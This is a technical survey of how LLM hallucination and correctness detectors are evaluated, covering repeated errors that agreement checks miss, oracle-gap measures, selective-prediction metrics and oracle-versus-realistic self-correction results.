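Suppose Llama-3-70B had answered Chris Rea nine times and Elkie Brooks once. The entailment matrix would be the same as before, apart from small differences due to wording, but the model's usual answer would now be right. No formula that uses only the matrix can distinguish the two cases, because the matrix records only which answers match.

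The problem is worst for self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues count an error as self-consistent only if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all mean the same thing.

These errors put a limit on AUROC that is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of wrong answers that the model repeats every time and v the share of right answers that it repeats every time. If we draw one wrong and one right answer at random, both are unanimous with probability wv. The detector can do no better than a tie on those pairs, which counts as half. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC is at most

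1 − wv/2.

With half of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones unanimous, the limit is 0.775.

The share of errors that are unanimous varies widely between tasks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sampled several responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. Among questions with hallucinated answers, all the responses fell into one group 39% of the time on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% of the time on a set of financial summaries. If 90% of the right answers were also unanimous, semantic entropy could reach an AUROC of at most 0.82 on the first set and 0.55 on the second. These limits do not strictly apply to methods that use graded entailment scores, since small differences in wording might carry some information.

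The problem may be worse in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors on science questions for Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the remaining errors therefore could not be detected by checking agreement between samples.

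*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that a stronger model often repeated the same wrong answer. Students in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The two models were about equally accurate overall. Both are now old, and newer models may have a different mix of errors.

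### Repeated and varying errors in four models

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They took three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They counted a question as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct answer. The error was repeated if at least two of the answers matched and varying if all three differed. Tan and colleagues define repeated errors much more strictly.

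The detector's risk score was the amount of disagreement among the three answers. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, its AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones. The lowest values are worse than guessing, probably because a question counts as correct if any of its three answers is right. The correct group therefore includes questions on which the model's answers differed, and these can show more disagreement than a repeated error.

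Darshan and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because they used agreement both to define the groups and to detect the errors. A varying error is one where all three answers differ, which also gives the highest possible disagreement score. If both calculations match answers in the same way, a correctly answered question can at most tie that score. An AUROC of 0.963 for varying errors then means only that about 7% of the correctly answered questions also had three different answers.

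To reduce the circularity, they kept the groups fixed and changed the risk score. One new score measured word overlap between the full responses, and the other measured their similarity in meaning. Varying errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations, but the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with word overlap and 0.08–0.26 with similarity in meaning.

These scores still came from the same three responses that defined the groups. For one model, LLaDA, the researchers drew 18 responses to each of 150 questions, using nine to assign the groups and the other nine to detect the errors. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA in all 50 random splits. On PopQA it nearly disappeared, averaging 0.065 for word overlap and 0.019 for meaning. So repeated errors seem harder to detect, but by less than the first comparison suggests, and perhaps not on every kind of question.

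The raw scores are still useful for explaining the detector's overall performance. Both groups' scores use the same right answers for comparison, so the AUROC for all errors is their average, weighted by the sizes of the groups. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were repeated, so the calculation is

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.609,

which matches the reported overall AUROC of 0.61. The last column below does the same calculation for all four models on TriviaQA:

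| Model | Share of errors repeated | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.674 |
| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.769 |

The detector's overall score is much higher on Dream than on LLaDA because Dream repeats fewer of its errors. The detector is no better than guessing on either model's repeated errors, and it does worse on Dream's varying errors than on LLaDA's. A ceiling for agreement signals estimated on one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

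The calculation also shows that nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in the repeated errors. If the detector ranked every varying error on LLaDA perfectly, its overall AUROC would rise only from 0.609 to 0.618.

The shares depend on how strictly two answers must match. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to entail the other, LLaDA's share of repeated errors on TriviaQA fell from 77% to 44%. Correct answers marked wrong explain very little of the effect. In an automated recheck of 387 repeated errors on TriviaQA, only four were correct.

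### Detecting repeated errors with other signals

LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, 128 in this study. Darshan and colleagues recorded when each token of the answer became fixed, how confident the model was beforehand and how its confidence changed at that moment. They trained a logistic regression on these features from single responses, without using information about agreement.

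Its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79 across the two models and three question sets, so an agreement signal can detect repeated errors, but with difficulty. Repeated errors were harder to detect than varying errors in all six cases, although for Dream the difference was statistically clear only on PopQA.

The timing features helped even though LLaDA's average confidence was useless for predicting errors. On TriviaQA, it was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. Anyone who recorded only the average would have concluded that the model's confidence contained no information about its errors.

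The researchers also trained detectors on progressively larger sets of features from LLaDA. Their AUROCs show how an estimated ceiling moves as inputs are added:

| Inputs | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between final answers | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Agreement at every step | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus overlap in the text | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| All consistency features | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
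| All features, including timing and the question | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

On TriviaQA, much of the improvement came from comparing more of the text the model had already produced, because reducing each response to a short answer had discarded useful evidence.

For ordinary language models, token probabilities can add some information. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, when all the responses to a question had the same meaning, token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations had less token uncertainty than the typical right answer.

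Activations do better. Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on two sets of errors of equal size, one self-consistent and one varying. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
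| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on its own and a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The probes have an advantage over the other detectors because they were trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one of two question sets and tested them on the other, the AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 with the model's own activations, and to between 0.79 and 0.88 with both models' activations.

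The second model reads the first model's answer but doesn't have to write one, and it doesn't have to be large. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations.

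A second model can also help without any training. Gorbett and Jana used Qwen-7B to measure how improbable OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU were. This measure had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo's own uncertainty. A second model isn't always better, though. On TriviaQA, the probabilities that Qwen-7B assigned to Llama-3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.885 for Llama's own token probabilities.

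Consulting a second model only when the first model's answer seems uncertain takes less compute, but it can miss the errors where help is needed most. Xue and colleagues tested a detector that accepts answers when agreement among the first model's responses is very high, rejects them when it is very low and calls the second model for the rest. Checking 40% to 49% of questions was enough to get 70% of the improvement, but getting 95% required checking 72% to 87%. Self-consistent errors have very high agreement, so this detector would accept them without calling the second model unless it checked nearly every question.

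A verifier is also of little use when it makes the same error as the model it checks. In an exploratory comparison, Ding paired three GPT models with three Claude models by size class. In the two smaller classes, the paired models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) likewise argues that only an independently trained judge can detect errors that a model repeats with high confidence.

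For some questions, even an independent judge can't reliably tell which answers are wrong. Chauhan gave three models 500 questions that have no known answer, and they made up confident answers to 88% to 93% of them. No detector based on agreement, token probabilities or a judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.59. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B did no better than guessing. One on an earlier layer reached 0.63, but that is a weak signal, and the estimate is based on only 36 acceptable responses. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions before scoring the answers, so that the system can decline to answer or look for evidence.

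## Measuring the gap and finding its causes

The size of an oracle gap depends on how researchers measure it. On the dental exam, with OSS-120B explaining before it answers, a predictor makes 78 correct verdicts out of 98 from metadata and 88 with the judge's majority labels, a gap of 10.2 percentage points. An outcome oracle would make 98 correct verdicts, 20 more than the predictor makes from metadata. Researchers can instead measure how well a predictor ranks the answers by risk, which matters when a system can choose how many to accept.

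### Distance from perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot use the outcome oracle's curve as their standard. If the language model's accuracy is *a*, selective accuracy on this curve is 1 up to a coverage of *a*, and *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. For OSS-120B, *a* is 71/98, or 0.7245, so a perfect ordering would give a selective accuracy of 0.906 at 80% coverage.

The metadata predictor accepted 77 answers, of which 64 (83.1%) were right. A perfect ordering would place all 71 right answers among its first 77, for an accuracy of 92.2%, so the gap at this coverage is 9.1 points. Accepting 77 answers at random would give 72.4% on average, so the predictor's accuracy is a little more than halfway from random to perfect ordering.

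The gap can look quite different at another coverage, so researchers often average over all of them. They plot selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy, against coverage and measure the area under the curve. With perfect ordering, the risk is 0 up to *a* and 1 − *a*/*c* after that, which gives an area of

(1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*.

For OSS-120B, a perfect ordering gives an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.042. The area is above zero because even a perfect ordering has to include wrong answers once the right ones run out. A random ordering has the same risk at every coverage, so its area is 1 − *a*, or 0.276, where *a* is the model's accuracy.

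### Excess area and the prediction rejection ratio

Excess area is the area under a predictor's risk-coverage curve minus the area under a perfect predictor's curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues credit both measures to Geifman and colleagues in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024).

The prediction rejection ratio, usually credited to Andrey Malinin and colleagues, expresses the result as a fraction. It divides the area between the random curve and the predictor's curve by the area between the random curve and the perfect one. For the earlier example with 100 answers in three risk bands, the results are:

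| Order of the answers | Area under the curve | Excess area | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.034 | 0 | 1 |
| Three risk bands | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.250 | 0.216 | 0 |

Excess area is hard to compare between language models. Subtracting the perfect curve was meant to remove the effect of the model's own accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite two studies showing that it does not. By the formulas above, a random ordering has an excess area of −*a* ln *a*. This is 0.23 for OSS-120B but only 0.05 for a model that gets 95% of questions right, so the same random ordering would appear almost five times better on the more accurate model.

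Both measures also give a lot of weight to a few very confident errors. If the most confident of 98 answers is wrong, the error raises the selective risk at every coverage, and the risk is 100% when the system accepts only that answer. This error adds 0.053 to the area, about seven times the 0.007 added by an error in 49th place. Traub and colleagues argue that this weighting can make the area worse even when the model or the ranking has improved. Dividing the excess area by its value for a random ordering does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on the same area.

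One proposal is to count accepted errors as a share of all questions, including those the system rejects. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 49th place. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, this changed the ranking of the scores on five.

The rejection ratio can also be computed from this kind of area. It then always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to a report that already includes AUROC. In the three-band example, the ratio is 0.55 by this method and 0.57 by the other, so a report should specify the method.

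Tied scores cause a more practical problem. An agreement count from five attempts has at most five different values, so many answers share the same score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a widely used program that treats tied answers as if they had a real order. In the three-band example, 60 answers share the lowest risk, and six of them are wrong. Such a program would report an excess area of about 0.23 if those six come first among the 60 in the data file, and about 0.04 if they come last. The correct value is 0.092, because a system has no basis for accepting one tied answer before another.

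### The share of the gap recovered

A simpler measure is the realistic method's gain over a baseline, divided by the oracle's gain over the same baseline. For OSS-120B with the explanation first, the always-right baseline makes 71 correct verdicts, so metadata recovers

(78 − 71) / (88 − 71) = 7/17 = 41%.

The percentage depends heavily on the baseline, the ceiling and the unit of measurement:

| Measure | Baseline | Metadata | Ceiling | Share recovered |
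|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, compared with majority labels | 71 | 78 | 88 | 41% |
| Correct verdicts, compared with an outcome oracle | 71 | 78 | 98 | 26% |
| Correct verdicts, with coin tosses as the baseline | 49 | 78 | 88 | 74% |
| Wrong answers caught | 0 | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.894 | 60% |

All five figures describe the same predictor. For accuracy, the always-right baseline is the most sensible choice, because a system can match it without any predictor. Comparing with coin tosses credits metadata with 22 correct verdicts that could be had without a predictor.

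The share also becomes unstable when the oracle's gain is small. The table below gives the gains over the always-right baseline for all eight oracle conditions that Susanto and colleagues tested:

| Model and prompt | Form of label | Metadata's gain | Oracle's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer first | Rate | −2 | 9 | −22% |
| | Majority | −2 | 8 | −25% |
| GPT-4o, explanation first | Rate | 5 | 4 | 125% |
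| | Majority | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| OSS-120B, answer first | Rate | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| | Majority | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| OSS-120B, explanation first | Rate | 7 | 16 | 44% |
| | Majority | 7 | 17 | 41% |

The 125% comes from the case where the predictor did worse with the true hallucination rates than without them. One more correct verdict in that oracle condition would lower the share to 100%, and one fewer would raise it to 167%. In the last row, the same changes would give 39% and 44%.

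Even the 41% is very uncertain. Metadata's gain of 7 is the 14 wrong answers it caught minus the 7 right ones it flagged, and its margin of error is about ±9 verdicts. If we treat the oracle's gain as exact, the share could be anywhere from about −12% to 94%. With so few questions, a report should give both gains next to the percentage. If the oracle's gain could be zero, it is better to leave the percentage out.

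### Five sources of the gap

None of these measures explains why a predictor falls short. Rabanser and Papernot's theory limits the gap at each coverage to the sum of five terms:

- **Bayes noise** is uncertainty that the inputs cannot resolve.
- **Approximation error** comes from a classifier that is too weak to find the best answer its inputs allow.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost when the confidence score puts less reliable answers ahead of more reliable ones.
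- **Statistical noise** comes from measuring performance on a limited number of cases.
- **Residual error** includes imperfect training and differences between the test data and the training data.

The theory covers a classifier and its confidence score. In correctness prediction, the language model is the classifier and the correctness predictor supplies the score. Approximation error therefore comes mostly from the language model, and ranking error from the predictor.

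The formula for approximation error needs a correction. It compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the true label is 1. Suppose the label is 1 in 30% of cases, the inputs give no clue which ones, and a bad classifier always predicts 1. Both chances are 30%, so the formula gives an approximation error of zero. Bayes noise is 30 points and ranking error is zero, but the actual gap at 30% coverage is 70 points, which exceeds the theoretical bound. The bound holds if approximation error instead measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls below the best possible accuracy. The best possible accuracy here is 70%, so the approximation error is 40 points, which accounts for the rest of the gap. Even then, the terms can overlap, so they don't split the gap into exact parts.

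To study approximation error, Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The probability of the first answer token served as the confidence score. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | Excess area | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.65 |
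| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.65 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.65 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.63 |

They conclude that a more capable model has a smaller gap. The excess area did shrink, but the rejection ratio barely changed, so the larger model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap seems to have shrunk because the model made fewer errors.

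To measure Bayes noise, the MMLU questions were sorted by how well humans and language models agreed on them. The 4-billion-parameter model had an excess area of 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ordering has an expected excess area of at most 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so 0.316 is very high, and the rejection ratio on the noisiest quarter can't have been above 0.14.

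It is less clear that noise caused this. An MMLU question has a fixed answer, and people and models may disagree about it because it is hard. A predictor with more knowledge could then recognise some of the errors. Their experiment with artificial data separates the two explanations better. They generated points in two interlocking crescents and increased the random scatter until the crescents overlapped. The gap grew with the scatter, and no classifier could have removed the increase, because points from both crescents lay in the same places.

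Statistical noise shrinks as the number of test questions grows. At 95% confidence, the inequality in the proof allows an average over 98 answers to be off by up to 16 percentage points, and an average over 10,000 answers by up to 1.5 points. Choosing a cut-off on a small sample adds more error. If a team uses 98 questions to set a cut-off for 80% coverage, the coverage in use will typically differ from the target by about 4 points.

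In tests with image classifiers, the gap grew as the photographs became more heavily corrupted, and also when a cancer detector was used on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap could also grow when a correctness predictor trained on one dental exam is used on questions from another specialty.

### Why rescaling barely helps

Calibration, which many teams use to try to improve a confidence score, cannot change selective accuracy at any coverage if it keeps the scores in the same order. A system that accepts the highest-scoring 80% of answers will accept the same ones as before.

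Rabanser and Papernot closely examine temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for the possible answers by one constant before converting them into probabilities. This can change how questions rank by confidence only when there are three or more possible answers. In their example, one question has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The model's confidence is 0.576 on the first question and 0.512 on the second. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. Such reversals require a particular pattern of scores and have little effect on the overall gap.

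Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows two of the image classifiers, a small convolutional network (CNN) and the larger ResNet-18:

| Method | CNN: excess area | CNN: calibration error | ResNet-18: excess area | ResNet-18: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
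| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but reduced its excess area by only 0.001. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the excess area by about a quarter. The networks' predictions differ more on some images than on others, so averaging changes the order of the confidence scores. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain images during training, also changes the order but reduced the excess area by less.

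Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from better predictions rather than better ranking. Averaging networks often improves accuracy, and excess area tends to fall as accuracy rises. A fairer test would keep one network's predictions and use the ensemble only to rank them.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether a better ordering is possible. They trained a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal activations, then compared these predictions with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the small network did much better than the original or temperature-scaled confidence, so the activations contained information that the confidence score did not capture. The small network did little better than the ensemble.

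### Which parts more work can remove

For a correctness predictor, the five sources call for different remedies:

| Source | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | New inputs, such as a second model's answer |
| Approximation error | A more accurate language model |
| Ranking error | A better predictor or more training questions |
| Statistical noise | More test questions |
| Residual error | Better training, and training questions similar to those in use |

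Bayes noise is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Adding test questions makes the measurement of the gap more precise but does not improve the predictor.

On the dental exam, the predictor still made 10 mistakes with the majority labels. These could be due to wrong answers with sound explanations, errors in the labels, or too few training questions. Training on several hundred more questions would show whether having too few was a cause.

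### How good a hallucination detector has to be

The 88 correct verdicts depend on the system having the true labels. A real detector would miss some hallucinations and raise false alarms, and a calculation shows how quickly these mistakes would cancel the oracle's gain.

With the majority labels, the predictor flags 27 answers, of which 22 are wrong and 5 are right. It accepts the other 71, of which 66 are right and 5 are wrong. Suppose a detector flags each of those 27 answers with probability R, its recall, and each of the other 71 with probability F, its false alarm rate. The system rejects every answer the detector flags and ignores the metadata.

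On average, it catches 22R + 5F wrong answers and flags 5R + 66F right ones. Starting from the 71 correct verdicts of the always-right baseline, the expected number of correct verdicts is

71 + (22R + 5F) − (5R + 66F) = 71 + 17R − 61F.

The expected accuracy is then:

| Recall | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
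| 70% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 84.9% | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| 100% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 83.6% | 77.3% |

Metadata alone, which is two numbers the system already has, gives an accuracy of 79.6%. A detector with 70% recall and 10% false alarms would do slightly worse, at 78.4%. With 90% recall and 5% false alarms, accuracy is about 85%.

False alarms do so much damage because most answers are right. Each percentage point of false alarms cancels the benefit of 3.6 points of recall. To match metadata, a detector needs 41% recall if it never raises a false alarm, 59% if it raises one on 5% of accepted answers, and 77% if it raises one on 10%.

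The calculation assumes that, both among answers the oracle predictor flagged and among those it didn't, the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right. With 70% recall and 10% false alarms, accuracy could be as low as 74% if the detector misses only flags on wrong answers and raises false alarms only on right ones. It could reach 95%, higher than with the true labels, if the mistakes fall where they help most. A strong language model that sometimes works out the right answer while checking an explanation would move accuracy some way toward 95%.

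The calculation is also a simplification, because it degrades the predictor's final flags instead of the hallucination labels. Researchers with the question-level data can do better by flipping some of the true labels at random, retraining the correctness predictor with the metadata included, and repeating this a few hundred times for each error rate. A well-trained predictor would learn to rely less on unreliable labels, so its accuracy should fall more slowly than in the table.

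### How current detectors compare

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, detect hallucinations in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They add small random changes to the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. They use the results to train a simple transformation of the model's activations that separates stable answers from unstable ones, then apply a detector to the transformed activations.

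On four question sets, the two main versions of Zhang and colleagues' method had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong final answer, so these figures do not show how well the method would find false statements in an explanation.

Suppose a detector's scores on the dental exam follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the answers it should flag and one for the rest. With an AUROC of 0.87 and the best cut-off, the detector would have a recall of about 49% and a false alarm rate of 5.5%. It would recover 29% of the oracle's gain, compared with 41% for metadata. Matching metadata would require an AUROC of about 0.91, and recovering 70% of the gain would require about 0.97.

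A detector's accuracy depends on its cut-off as well as its AUROC. On TruthfulQA, one version of Zhang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.866 and an accuracy of 66.5%, while the other had a lower AUROC of 0.837 but a higher accuracy of 77.6%.

### From errors in a score to errors in a verdict

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound on how much accuracy a detector loses by estimating a useful score instead of knowing it. In their case, the score is the probability that an answer stays the same when they disturb the model's internal state. Let e be the lowest error rate possible with the true score and a single cut-off. If a detector applies the same cut-off to an estimated score, then

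error rate ≤ e + B × (average absolute error of the estimate).

The constant B describes how many true scores lie near the cut-off. The share of answers with true scores within any distance d of the cut-off must be at most B × d. If the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is 0.5, B is 2. An average error of 0.05 in the score would then add at most 10 percentage points to the error rate.

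A mistake in the score changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the cut-off, so the mistake must be larger than the distance between the true score and the cut-off. If few true scores are that close to the cut-off, few verdicts change.

However, the proof also requires the size of a detector's mistakes to be unrelated to how close the true score is to the cut-off, an assumption Zhang and colleagues do not state. Otherwise a detector could be exact for clear cases and make all its mistakes on close ones. With evenly spread scores and an average error of 0.05, such mistakes could reverse up to 45% of the verdicts, far more than the 10% in the bound. This is a serious limitation because real detectors may well make larger mistakes on difficult cases.

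For a true yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 0.5, the bound holds without the extra assumption. An estimated probability has to be off by at least 0.5 to change the verdict, so the share of changed verdicts is at most twice the average error. The oracle predictor's flags on the dental exam are such a label. They are wrong about 10 of the 98 answers, and metadata is wrong about 20. A detector that estimates the flags with an average error of at most 0.05 will therefore do at least as well as metadata on these answers.

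The other term, e, can also be large. Zhang and colleagues used answer stability directly to detect errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 80.7% accuracy. If that is close to the best this score can do, even a perfect estimate of stability would leave nearly one in five verdicts wrong.

### What to report

A report of an oracle condition should begin with what the label contains, who or what made it, and what information that judge had. "Upper bound with hallucination labels" is too vague a description if the judge could see the correct answer. The report should also identify which future detectors the bound applies to and give the label's error rates from a human check.

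The results should include how many of the language model's answers were right and wrong and, for every condition, how many wrong answers were caught and how many right answers were flagged. Readers can then calculate accuracy, precision and recall for either class, and the share of the gap recovered, measured from any baseline. Any percentage of the gap should come with its baseline, its ceiling and a margin of error. For area measures, the report should explain how it handles ties and rejected answers.

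The realistic and oracle conditions should use the same questions, training method and procedure for choosing a cut-off. Otherwise, part of the gap may come from those differences. If the oracle condition scores lower than the realistic one, as happened once on the dental exam, researchers should report that the trained predictor did not reach the upper bound.

Developers could use a table of expected accuracy at different recall and false alarm rates to see how good their detector has to be. The most useful addition would be a file with one row per question, containing the correct answer, the model's answer, the inputs, the oracle label and the verdict in each condition. For the dental exam, the file would need only 98 rows for each model and prompt. With it, other researchers could see which mistakes the labels corrected and which they caused, and rerun the test with weaker labels.

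## When a ceiling is taken for a target

An upper bound is easy to mistake for a forecast. In two other areas of language model research, self-correction and choosing among several models, researchers have measured an oracle's score and then run realistic tests, so the two results can be compared.

### Revising answers with and without the answer key

In self-correction, a model answers a question, looks for problems in its answer and then answers again. Some early papers reported that this greatly improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only when its answer was wrong.

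They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, allowing up to two rounds of revision, and then ran both rounds without the answer key. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
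| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy cannot fall when the answer key is used, because the model never revises a right answer, but it fell in all six cases without the key. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost 5 dollars. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost 75 dollars, but changed the total to 37.50 dollars when asked to find problems with its answer.

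To check whether the gains with the key had much to do with reasoning, Huang and colleagues also kept the key but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. After a wrong first answer on CommonSenseQA, four options remain, so two guesses find the right one half the time and four guesses always find it. Two guesses raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%. GPT-3.5's own revisions were only slightly better than guessing, and GPT-4's were worse.

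### What error prediction would add to revision

In these experiments, the answer key served as a perfect correctness predictor. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides counts that show how much such a predictor is worth. Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers without a key and recorded how many wrong answers they repaired and how many right ones they spoiled. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

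change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × repair rate − *a* × damage rate.

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. A model that starts at 95% accuracy needs a repair rate 19 times its damage rate to keep the same accuracy. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

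On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B first got 2,921 of 3,270 questions right. Revision corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers and made 159 right ones wrong. The table adds two hypothetical predictors, one perfect and one imperfect, that decide which answers to revise. The imperfect one flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to how the revision turns out.

| Answers revised | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy |
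|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 89.3% |
| All | 122 | 159 | 88.2% |
| Those flagged by the imperfect predictor | 61 | 8 | 90.9% |
| Only the wrong ones | 122 | 0 | 93.1% |

Even a modestly accurate predictor would make a harmful procedure useful. But a perfect predictor would still leave 227 answers wrong, because the model cannot always correct the answers that the predictor flags.

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it, with mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier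 was tested on independent data.

### One method, two sources of verification

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports oracle and realistic results separately for the same method. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If a check finds the final answer wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step, and the system discards that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the steps that remain. In the oracle condition, the system checks the final answer against the answer key, which does not show where the mistake is. In the realistic condition, the model checks its own answer.

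The table gives averages over their eight models, which have 3 to 120 billion parameters. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Questions | Ordinary reasoning | Step by step, no correction | Corrected, key checks | Corrected, model checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 39.1% | 51.6% | 75.3% | 52.5% |
| AIME | 18.4% | 33.0% | 44.4% | 32.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 33.1% | 38.4% | 57.5% | 39.6% |
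| CommonSenseQA | 78.6% | 79.5% | 93.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | 33.6% | 40.3% | 66.4% | 43.0% |

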